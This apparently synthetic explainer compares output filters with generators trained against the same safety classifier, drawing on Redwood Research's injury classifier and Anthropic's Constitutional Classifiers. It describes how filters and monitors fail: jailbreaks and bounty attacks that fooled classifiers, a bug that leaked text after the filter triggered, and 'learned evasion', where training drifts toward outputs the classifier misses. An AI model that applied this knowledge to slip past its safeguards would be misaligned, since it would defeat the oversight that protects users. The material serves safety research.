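# Output filters compared with generators trained to avoid the same content

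## Two ways to use a classifier of unwanted text

Output filtering and safety training are two ways to keep a language model from showing its users unwanted text, such as insults, descriptions of injury, or instructions for making a weapon. Both can use the same classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to have the unwanted property. A developer can run the classifier on the language model's output and hold back whatever scores too high. The developer can also use the scores during training so that the language model learns to write less of the unwanted text, then release it without the classifier. A developer can also do both. The disagreement is over which method to rely on more, and over what happens to a classifier once a model has trained on its scores.

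The generator is a language model that answers a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer on one run and a bad one on the next, so a generator has a rate of bad answers rather than a single pass or fail result.

Acting on the classifier's score also requires a threshold, $\tau$. The system rejects an answer $y$ whenever its score $t(y)$ satisfies $t(y) \geq \tau$. A filter is a classifier with a threshold, used to determine what the user sees. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) call the whole arrangement filtered generation. Their experiments use scores from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

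### One request through each design

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an early chatbot study, shows the two designs side by side, both built with the same kind of safety classifier. The researchers, at Facebook, worked with a 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model that had picked up offensive language from Reddit.

The filtered version leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The classifier first scores the user's message. If the message passes, the generator writes a reply, and the classifier scores that too. If either fails, the user gets a fixed sentence beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" or a change of subject to a topic drawn at random from 1,087 judged safe. This substitute is added to the conversation history, and the generator continues as if it had written it.

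In the trained version, the classifier is used only before the model is deployed. Xu and colleagues ran it over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged the latest message or the reply the generator was meant to imitate, they replaced that target reply with a safe one. In one conversation, a speaker remarked on a stranger's ugliness and the other answered with an insult, so the new target reply proposed talking about paddleboarding instead. They then trained the generator in the ordinary way on the altered data, adjusting how often it saw altered and unaltered examples so that evasive replies would not crowd out normal conversation. When a user writes to this model, its reply goes straight to the user, and no second model checks or discards it.

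They chose not to delete the flagged examples. They argued that a generator trained without abusive messages would not learn how to respond to them, and that theirs tended to copy its input.

Developers now often train by reinforcement learning instead of editing the examples. The generator writes answers to practice prompts, the classifier scores each answer, and an update to the weights makes the better-scoring answers more probable. In its simplest form the reward is

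$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) - \lambda\, t(x,y),$$

where $u$ measures how useful the answer $y$ is to the prompt $x$, $t$ is the classifier's score, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about the second relative to the first. Ball and Haupt describe training of this general kind, which lowers the chance that the filter will reject an answer, as standard practice. The signal may come straight from the filter or pass through data on which answers people prefer. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, outputs that the safety team flags can lead to changes in the reward models that score answers in training, so one detection effort can serve both designs.

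### What a filter does with flagged text

The simplest response is to block the text and give the user a refusal. Replacing the text is gentler, and some newer methods are more elaborate than the canned reply of 2020. When a safety classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic may pass the request to a less capable model, which answers instead. If the user has switched this off, Anthropic pauses the conversation.

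The system can also discard a flagged answer and draw another from the same generator, repeating until one passes. This is called rejection sampling. If $A$ is the probability that the filter accepts a draw, each acceptable answer reaches the user with its original probability divided by $A$, so acceptable answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Rejected answers never reach the user, and the system needs $1/A$ draws on average.

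A system that redraws needs a limit on attempts, with a refusal at the end, because each attempt gives a bad answer another chance to pass the filter. If every answer the generator can give to a prompt is bad, and the filter misses 5% of bad answers, blocking shows the user a bad answer one time in twenty. Unlimited redrawing shows the user one every time, after an average of twenty draws.

### Where a filter can stand

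A filter on the prompt saves money because it runs before the generator does, but it can judge only what the user asked. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a harmless request to an image or video generator that produces an inappropriate picture. Catching that requires a filter on the output.

A filter that checks the finished answer has the most information, but the system must either hold the whole answer back until the check is over or show text that it may have to retract. Since chatbots normally display their answers as they write them, much recent work runs the filter while the answer is being generated. *Qwen3Guard*, a family of open classifiers, includes one built for this. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the prompt goes to the generator and the classifier at the same time, and the surrounding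 software can stop the exchange at that point. If it continues, the classifier receives each token as soon as the generator produces it, and the software can cut the answer off at any time.

A filter that judges unfinished text can err because the meaning may depend on what comes next. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that, because of this missing context, such filters stop sensitive but harmless answers and hold up less well against prompts designed to defeat them. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a question of when to run the classifier. For an answer of $T$ tokens, a filter on the finished text makes one judgment, at token $T$, and a token-by-token filter makes $T$ judgments. The *SentGuard* filter judges at the end of each sentence. A buffer holds back the newest sentence while the classifier scores everything so far and the generator writes the next one, so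 the user sees the text about one sentence late.

Over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. A filter that judges an answer ten times has ten chances to raise a false alarm, and a classifier that does well on whole answers can do badly on pieces of them. When Yu and colleagues applied a *Qwen3Guard* model made for whole answers sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged 45% of the safe answers in one of these test sets.

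A classifier can also look at the prompt and answer together, since some answers look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system for Claude. Some checks run only after the user has the answer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. Such monitoring can lead to a banned account or a better classifier, but unlike filtering, it can't keep the answer from the user.

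### Misses, false alarms and what still gets through

A filter can make two kinds of error. A miss is an output that has the unwanted property but passes the filter. A false alarm is a harmless output or request that the filter blocks. The miss rate $m$ is the share of bad outputs that pass, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of harmless outputs that the filter blocks.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error, misses or false alarms, but increases the other. Medical tests have the same tradeoff, which *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with a blood-based measure for prostate cancer. At a cutoff of 0.08, the test missed 2% of significant cancers and raised a false alarm for 84% of the men without one. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 on the same test increased misses to 28% and reduced false alarms to 43%.

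How strict a classifier should be depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm. Artificial Analysis suggests tolerating a few misses in consumer chat and creative tools, and accepting more false alarms in clinical tools or child safety. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch.

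A good enough filter could bring both rates to zero for some policies, but not for all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a generator able to produce any finite string, a computable filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The theorem doesn't show how often a real filter errs, so the rates still have to be measured.

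What a developer usually wants to know is how much of the text that users actually see is still bad. Let $b$ be the generator's base rate, the share of its raw outputs that have the property. Pick one raw output at random. With probability $b$ it is bad, and the filter then passes it with probability $m$, so bad outputs that pass make up a share $bm$ of the total. With probability $1-b$ it is harmless, and the filter passes it with probability $1-f$, which adds $(1-b)(1-f)$. Users see these two groups and no others, so the bad share of what they see is

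$$\frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

Doctors call one minus this fraction the negative predictive value, which is the chance that a patient with a negative test is healthy. Monaghan and colleagues give the formula.

Suppose that 2% of a generator's outputs are bad, and that its filter misses 10% of the bad ones and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. These are invented figures. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Total |
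|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Harmless | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

Users see 9,330 outputs, of which 20, or about 0.21%, are bad, so the filter has cut the rate roughly ninefold. It has also blocked 490 harmless outputs along with 180 bad ones, so nearly three quarters of its blocks were mistakes, even though its false-alarm rate sounds low. With $m$ fixed, blocking more harmless outputs (a higher $f$) slightly raises the bad share, because it removes harmless text from the total.

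The result also depends heavily on $b$. If half of the generator's outputs are bad, as they might be if most prompts came from people trying to get bad text, the share rises to 9.5% with the same filter. An average over all users can hide this increase.

For a trained generator with no filter, $m$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, and the formula reduces to the generator's new base rate. To match the filter in the example, training would have to lower the base rate from 2% to 0.21%. The trained generator can also have false alarms, when it declines harmless requests (over-refusal).

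### Two things called evasion

The word "evasion" refers to two different events in this literature. In the first, a user writes a prompt that gets bad output past the safeguards. This is a jailbreak, and it may defeat the filter, the generator's training or both. Cunningham and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of the harmful questions in a domain, because an attacker who has found one does not have to start over for each question. Deliberate evasion of this sort happens after release and does not change the model's weights.

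The other happens during training, with no attacker present. The reward $u - \lambda t$ includes the classifier's score but no measure of whether the text is really bad, so a harmless answer and a bad answer that the classifier misses get the same safety credit. If the bad answer is easier to reach, or more useful as measured by $u$, training will favour it. Ball and Haupt argue that ordinary training against a filter tends to concentrate outputs just on the passing side of the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. They also cite a 2025 experiment in monitoring models' written reasoning, in which researchers warned that too much optimisation pressure can produce obfuscation. *Learned evasion* is a fair name for this, as long as it isn't taken to imply intention.

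The table shows why it matters for the choice between designs. In an idealised case, training removes exactly the 180 bad outputs that the classifier flags and leaves the other 20. The base rate drops to about 0.2%, the same rate that the filter achieved. But adding the same filter to the trained generator catches none of the remaining bad outputs, and the roughly 5% of outputs that it still blocks are all harmless. A developer who checks progress by reading what the classifier flags will find no bad outputs there, and may wrongly conclude that none are left. Real training could end up better than this if the generator learns something more general than the classifier's verdicts, or worse if it shifts towards the kind of text that the classifier misses.

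### Four views

Researchers have focused on different parts of the formula. Some hold that a good filter makes training the generator nearly unnecessary, because $b$ hardly matters if $m$ is low enough. One project tried to get $m$ that low for injuries in machine-written fiction. Xu and colleagues thought that safety belongs in the generator's weights, partly because anyone who runs an openly released model can remove a separate filter. Ball and Haupt would train the generator to produce answers that the filter scores far from its threshold, on either side, so that the filter has fewer borderline cases to misclassify. Others would keep the classifier out of training and accept a higher $b$ so that they can still trust their estimate of $m$.

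## The view that a good filter makes training the generator nearly unnecessary

In August 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, began a project to make a language model continue any piece of fiction without describing an injury. The team planned to build a filter first and then train a generator that would not need one. They finished the filter but dropped the generator. They had come to think that a generator trained on a reliable classifier would be faster than a filtered one but hardly any safer. The mathematics of filtering supports this argument, but the argument depends on the classifier being reliable, and the project's results gave reasons to doubt that Redwood's was.

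### The two-step plan

Redwood Research used injuries in stories as a stand-in for the actions of future AI systems that could do great harm with a single action. It wanted practice at making sure that a model never does one particular thing. Injuries made a convenient test because most readers can recognise them, although nobody can write a program that defines them. The filter also had to preserve the quality of the stories, so that people who compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones would prefer the filtered ones about half the time.

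In step 1, filtered generation, the system redrew continuations until an injury classifier accepted one. In step 2, the team planned to distil this system into a single generator by training one model to behave as the generator and filter did together. They expected to use reinforcement learning, with the classifier supplying the reward.

The main reason for step 2 was that a system that runs a generator and a classifier several times for every sentence might be too slow to compete with an unfiltered one. Progress would also be easy to measure, because a classifier can check an output far more cheaply than a person can.

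### Building the injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished system. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury or made an earlier one worse. The contractors who labelled the training examples counted as an injury anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death.

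Many injuries are only implied, which makes them hard to detect. One of the project's early classifiers accepted a continuation in which a shot fired at a man "had the effect that you'd expect".

Ziegler and colleagues let a sentence pass only if the classifier estimated less than about a 0.2% chance that it was harmful. They had lowered this threshold as far as they could without judges seeing a clear loss of quality. If 100 draws in a row failed, the system output nothing.

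They then tried adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. In the second, a language model paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious passages using a software tool that helped them find the classifier's mistakes. The team replaced almost 19,000 ordinary training examples with examples from these rounds, so that any improvement would come from better data rather than more data.

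### What the filter achieved

Most of the reduction in injuries came from the strict threshold, before any adversarial training. Redwood Research estimated in May 2022 that 2.5% of unfiltered continuations contained an injury and that the first classifier cut this to 0.003%. The filter rejected over half of the generator's continuations, yet judges preferred the unfiltered text only about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

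The counts in the later paper fit this estimate. Out of 100,033 test examples, the first classifier passed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones and about 72,700 of the harmless ones, so roughly 0.003% of what it passed was injurious. With so few misses, chance alone could easily have changed the count to zero or four. The calculation also assumes one draw per prompt. When the system resamples, a violent prompt may take twenty draws, and the classifier could miss on any of them, so the team had to give such prompts more weight in their own estimates.

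Ziegler and colleagues compared the classifiers from before and after adversarial training:

| | Before | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious examples missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless examples blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered text (50% = no difference) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Contractor time per successful attack, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractor time per successful attack, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

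Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort needed to fool the classifier but made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In the May 2022 estimate, the failure rate on ordinary text fell from 0.003% to 0.002%, but the error bars were wide. The team had hoped for a system whose failures nobody could find, but a contractor could still find one in 26 minutes.

### Why Redwood dropped step 2

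By then Redwood Research had begun to look into using reinforcement learning to train a generator that would need no filter. The generator would have to match the filter's failure rate on its own, and Redwood thought this would require inventing special training algorithms. It then concluded that the main benefit of such a generator would be speed.

A developer could speed up generation more easily by using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the generator's acceptance rate to 99.9% and keeping the filter to catch the rest. The filter would then reject only one answer in a thousand, so resampling would add about 0.1% to the computation.

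Running the classifier still takes computation, which Redwood proposed to avoid by making the classifier an extra head on the generator. A language model converts the text so far into a large set of internal numbers, called activations, and a final layer called a head turns these into probabilities for the next token. A second small head can turn the same activations into an injury score. The generator has already done nearly all of the computation, so the score adds very little. Some deployed filters now use activation probes, which save computation in the same way.

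Redwood named LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, as one of several systems that already used one model to both generate and filter text. The team had not built a shared-head version of their own system. They expected that having one model do both jobs would cause some further loss, which they hoped would be small.

The team later added a note to this argument and two others in the same post, saying that the questions were "more subtle than we thought" and that they no longer completely stood by their claims. The note gave no reasons, so the argument has to be judged on its merits.

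### The distribution that filtering produces

Suppose that the generator gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$. Let $v(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A system that redraws until the filter accepts then samples from

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,v(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,v(x,y).$$

$Z$ is the probability that the filter accepts a draw, written $A$ in the previous section. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and that the filter rejects the first. Then $Z$ is 0.45, and the probabilities of the other two answers rise to 0.67 and 0.33, so the second is still twice as likely as the third.

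Many other generators would also never give the rejected answer. One of them always gives the third. To say which changes the original least, researchers use the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. Take any $q$ that puts no weight on rejected answers. On the accepted answers $p$ equals $Z q^*$, and substituting this into the definition gives

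$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \log Z.$$

The second term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = q^*$. The filtered distribution is therefore the closest one to the original that never produces a rejected answer, and its distance is $-\log Z$. Here $Z$ is 0.45, so the distance is 0.80, compared with 1.90 for the generator that always gives the third answer.

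*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) calls $q^*$ the gold model because it meets the constraint and otherwise leaves the generator unchanged.

### What ideal training would produce

Reinforcement learning on a language model often includes a penalty for moving away from the original, because a generator trained for reward alone can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. To compare such training with a filter, leave usefulness out of the reward and charge a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each rejected answer. Training then tries to maximise

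$$-\lambda \Pr_q(\text{rejected}) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the original. The best possible $q$ has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of every rejected answer by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, leaves the accepted answers alone, and rescales everything so that the total is 1. As *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) puts it, training on a pass/fail reward is in this ideal case a filter, because the odds between any two accepted answers never change.

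As the penalty $\lambda$ on rejected answers grows relative to $\beta$, the factor $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ shrinks towards zero and the trained generator approaches $q^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this convergence and gives formulas for each step of it. For a generator that starts at 45% acceptance, reaching 99.9% takes a $\lambda/\beta$ of about 7.1, which makes each rejected answer about 1,200 times less likely relative to the accepted ones. The trained generator's KL divergence from the original is then 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the filter.

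The strongest support for Redwood's argument is that a generator trained perfectly against a classifier would produce the same distribution of answers as the original generator filtered by that classifier. Training would not remove the filter's misses, because a bad answer that the classifier accepts would be as likely as before relative to a harmless accepted answer. The ideal trained generator would therefore be no safer than the filtered one, and its only advantage would be speed.

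Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) reached a similar view through statistics in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the desired behaviour as a target distribution, and fine-tuning and filtering as two ways to approximate it. For a dialogue system that must never curse, the target is the original model's distribution with every cursing answer removed. Choosing the wrong target and approximating it badly are separate failures. When a classifier defines the target, any cursing it misses stays in the target, so a better training algorithm will not remove it.

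### Where real training falls short

In practice, training falls short of the ideal, partly for fundamental reasons. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so training can make a forbidden answer very rare but cannot rule it out. Deleting a forbidden word from the model's choices at each step does rule it out, but also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining answers.

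Kim and colleagues also prove that no general method can succeed, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Suppose a generator writes a puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a filter accepts only correct solutions, which it can check easily. A generator that matched the filtered distribution token by token would have to determine, while still writing the puzzle, whether it had a solution.

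Dymetman shows what can happen instead with a very small model. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the filter accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered distribution. As the pressure for acceptance increased, its output became less varied, until it generated a single sequence 99.6% of the time. Nearly all its output passed the filter, but the other eight acceptable sequences almost never appeared. Dymetman expects large models to tend toward the same loss of variety, though he offers this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

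A collapse of this kind affects safety as well as variety. The ideal generator produces the same proportion of harmful answers that the filter misses as filtering alone would, because training doesn't change the relative odds of accepted answers. That proportion can change if a generator settles on a few accepted answers, so its safety then depends on whether those few are harmless.

### Best-of-n sampling

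A developer can also use the classifier to choose among answers instead of passing or failing them. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the system draws $n$ answers and shows the one with the lowest score. This fixes the amount of computation in advance but doesn't guarantee a good answer. If all $n$ answers are bad, the user gets the least bad one, unless the system also applies a threshold.

When no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence from the original generator has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ draws falls at rank $r$ with density $nr^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

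$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For five draws this is 0.81, almost the same as for a filter that accepts 45% of answers. The filter needs 2.2 draws on average and never shows a rejected answer. Best-of-five always needs five draws, and about 5% of the time ($0.55^5$) the filter would have rejected all five.

The classifier's errors also affect the two methods differently. A filter doesn't rank the answers it accepts, whereas best-of-$n$ always picks the one with the lowest score. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ becomes more likely to pick a bad answer that the classifier has mistakenly scored as the safest.

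### What resampling costs

If the filter accepts a fraction $Z$ of draws, each answer takes $1/Z$ draws on average. That is 2.2 draws at 45% acceptance and 1.001 at 99.9%. Redwood's figure of 0.1% comes from the second case.

These figures apply when every prompt has the same acceptance rate. In Redwood's system, the filter rejected about 25% of random examples but 50–60% of the draws made during resampling, because difficult prompts need more draws. Suppose one prompt has an acceptance rate of 95% and another 25%. With one draw per prompt, an average of 40% of draws fail. Getting one accepted answer to each prompt takes about five draws in total, on average, of which about three, or 60%, fail.

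For the same reason, an average acceptance rate of 99.9% doesn't guarantee that every prompt gets an answer. If the generator never produces an acceptable answer to one prompt in a thousand and always does for the rest, the average is 99.9%, but on that one prompt the system would redraw until it reached its limit on attempts. On a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate, Redwood's limit of 100 draws would leave the user without an answer 37% of the time.

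Training the generator before filtering can greatly reduce the number of draws needed when acceptable answers are rare. Kim and colleagues tested the combination on two tasks unrelated to safety. In the first, a text had to contain the word "amazing". Training aimed at the filtered distribution raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, which cut the average number of draws per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. In the second, a story with an unhappy opening had to end happily, and training raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306.

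They also found that the distance from the gold model to the trained generator is the sum of two parts: the distortion that remains after filtering, and $-\log$ of the new acceptance rate. Reducing the total therefore limits both. Asking the model to use the word "amazing" also raised acceptance, but the filtered texts became less varied and tended to use the word near the start. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that training has left the rest of the generator's behaviour intact.

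### How reliable the classifier was

All of this assumes the classifier's judgments are correct. Four months after its first account of the project, Redwood Research published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which described the original post's tone as too positive and reported a clear failure. A team member had spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

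The team also found that the classifier had learned little from the adversarial examples. At a threshold of 50%, where it rejects a sentence only if it rates injury as more likely than not, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back from training as harmless, although contractors had labelled 79% of those in the training set as injurious. Any protection it gave against such text came from the strict threshold, which can reject a sentence even when the classifier gives it a 99% chance of being safe.

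Redwood blamed the small size of its models and its own choices. The contractors' examples were mostly ambiguous, so the classifier had seen few blatant injuries in disguise. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. In Filan's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led the project, called the results "a little bit disappointing".

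An unreliable classifier makes a filter less effective, but that isn't necessarily a reason to prefer training. A generator trained on the same classifier would learn from the same errors, and would be safer than the filter only if it learned to avoid injury more generally.

### When a redraw is a good substitute

Redwood could reject half of its generator's output because a story can continue in many ways. If the hero doesn't get hurt in the next sentence, he can talk or leave instead. Ziegler agreed with Filan that some tasks have fewer acceptable outputs. Winning a game of Go requires particular moves, and a proof has to be correct. He expected a filter as strict as Redwood's to do more damage on those tasks. If only a few answers are good and the filter wrongly rejects them, sampling again produces something worse.

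The test of quality was fairly easy even for fiction. Judges compared single sentences, so they could not see whether repeatedly changing a long story's course would make it worse. Redwood Research had also noticed early on that fewer than 1% of random excerpts were at all likely to lead to an injury, so an average over such excerpts mostly measures how the filter behaves when there is nothing to avoid.

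The proposal to train the generator up to 99.9% acceptance also risks teaching it to evade the filter. Redwood measured the filter's miss rate on text from one generator, and training changes the generator, so that rate may no longer hold. Korbak and colleagues note that language models can exploit errors in the models that score them. Redwood's proposal is a milder version of the training it was meant to replace, and it carries some of the same risk.

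The team let contractors write any continuation they liked, including ones their generator would almost never produce, partly because a future system might behave very differently in rare situations. They also argued that a generator should not be able to evade a classifier built from the same base model. This argument matters more to people who would keep the classifier out of training.

### Back to training the generator

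Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, had never been sure that the classifier was the harder part. He thought it might be just as hard to verify that a generator meets the standard a classifier has learned. A developer can avoid much of that problem by using a filter, which checks each answer as it appears. A generator released without a filter has to meet the standard on every prompt it receives, and nobody can test them all beforehand. Christiano's doubt is a reason to study step 2, but it also gives developers who can keep the filter running a reason to do so.

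After the disappointing results, Redwood Research itself suggested going back to the generator. Its classifier could fail just because it didn't recognize that a sentence described an injury. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but the team would learn little from that about the failures they feared most, in which a capable system does something harmful that it could have avoided.

Redwood proposed changing the task so that failing it would require competence. Only vivid descriptions of injuries would count as failures, and the end product would be a fine-tuned generator instead of a classifier. A model too weak to understand injuries would almost never describe one vividly by chance. A model that did describe one vividly would have to know something about how such descriptions work, so it should be able to learn to avoid them. Redwood presented this as informed speculation. For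 its next experiments, it chose simpler tasks in which a program could recognise every failure.

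## How filters guard deployed language models

Redwood Research built its injury filter as an experiment, but companies now run filters on models with millions of users, some of whom work hard to get past them. Anthropic has described its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, in unusual detail. They are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

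Anthropic's researchers turned to filters partly because more training had produced disappointing results. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that they fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, but what it learned from ordinary text did not reliably carry over to code.

A filter is also easier to change than a generator. If the policy changes, or someone finds a way around the filter, the developer can retrain a small classifier without touching the generator, and can test the new version on stored conversations before releasing it. The developer can also choose which users get the filter. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5, which has filters on hacking and biology, while a few vetted organisations get Mythos 5 with some of those filters turned off.

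Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and uses a filter to catch what gets past that training. This is a more modest position than the one Redwood Research once took.

### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. It permits high-school chemistry and explanations of household chemicals. In Anthropic's example, mustard is allowed but mustard gas isn't.

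To turn the rules into training data, the team uses a helpful-only model, which is trained to assist with any request, even a harmful one. This model writes requests for each category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removes any examples in which the first one refused. The team makes more examples by translating the remaining ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply ordinary harmless requests.

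Nobody has to collect examples of a new danger by hand, so the team can respond quickly when it finds a weakness. But a classifier trained this way learns from harmful requests generated by a language model, and real attackers may write differently.

The first system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the prompt, and the output classifier read the answer without the prompt. Some prompts ask for an answer in a form that can't be understood without seeing the prompt, so the team trained the input classifier to block those prompts too.

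Each of the two classifiers needs its own threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without raising too many false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they allowed at most 0.5% more refusals in long conversations and a false-alarm rate of 5% on single questions. They also allowed 5% more refusals on OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal.

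When false alarms must stay under a limit, the list of permitted topics also helps to catch attacks. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry raises fewer false alarms at any given threshold, so the team can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without exceeding the limit.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

The output classifier produces a score $z_t$ after each token of the answer, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score gets too high. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 4 means 98%.

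Each training label applies to a whole answer, though. Let $h$ be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_t$ be the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens. The usual penalty for a wrong estimate, called binary cross-entropy, is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(h, p_t) = -h\log p_t - (1-h)\log(1-p_t),$$

which is near zero for a confident correct estimate and large for a confident wrong one. Training adds up this penalty over every token. It also includes a smaller term that keeps the classifier good at predicting the next word, which helps to stabilise what it learned as a language model.

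The simplest estimate is $p_t = \sigma(z_t)$. But a filter can't take back its decision to stop an answer, so what matters in practice is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because each example then corrects the classifier at only one token. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \leq t} \sigma(z_s).$$

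The weight $\omega$ started at 0 and rose to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A filter may stop an answer only after harmful text has reached the user. When Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 full answers to jailbreak prompts, the system blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer that the output classifier caught, they then kept only the text that would have appeared before the classifier stopped it. A language model judged 117 of these fragments already harmful. So in about 1.2% of the attempts, the user would have received harmful text even though the classifier correctly flagged the answer.

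Ordinary software bugs can also make a good classifier ineffective. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered.

### What the first system achieved

Sharma and colleagues ran automated attacks on a practical version of the system, in which classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded when Claude had only its own safety training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added.

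The 86% is high by design because the team had discarded prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model. The experiment shows how much protection a filter can add to one generator's training. It didn't test a generator trained against the same classifiers, so it can't show whether a classifier works better as a filter or as a training signal.

The filter also refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19. That increase was not statistically significant, although Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable one on chemistry questions. They estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required. Nearly all the text the classifiers processed was in the prompts, which averaged about 19,000 tokens, compared with 600 for the answers.

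Before this, the team had tested an earlier prototype. It invited 405 participants through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. They could win up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of facts drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer needed at least half the points that the helpful-only model earned to count as a success.

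The participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours on the task, based on usage logs, and sent in 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, none answered more than five. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, gaining points with very long answers or with general science of little use to someone building a weapon.

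The main problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The result is good evidence that a strict filter can resist human attackers for a long time, but much weaker evidence that a filter people would tolerate could do the same.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the participants' prompts:

| Protection | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
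|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

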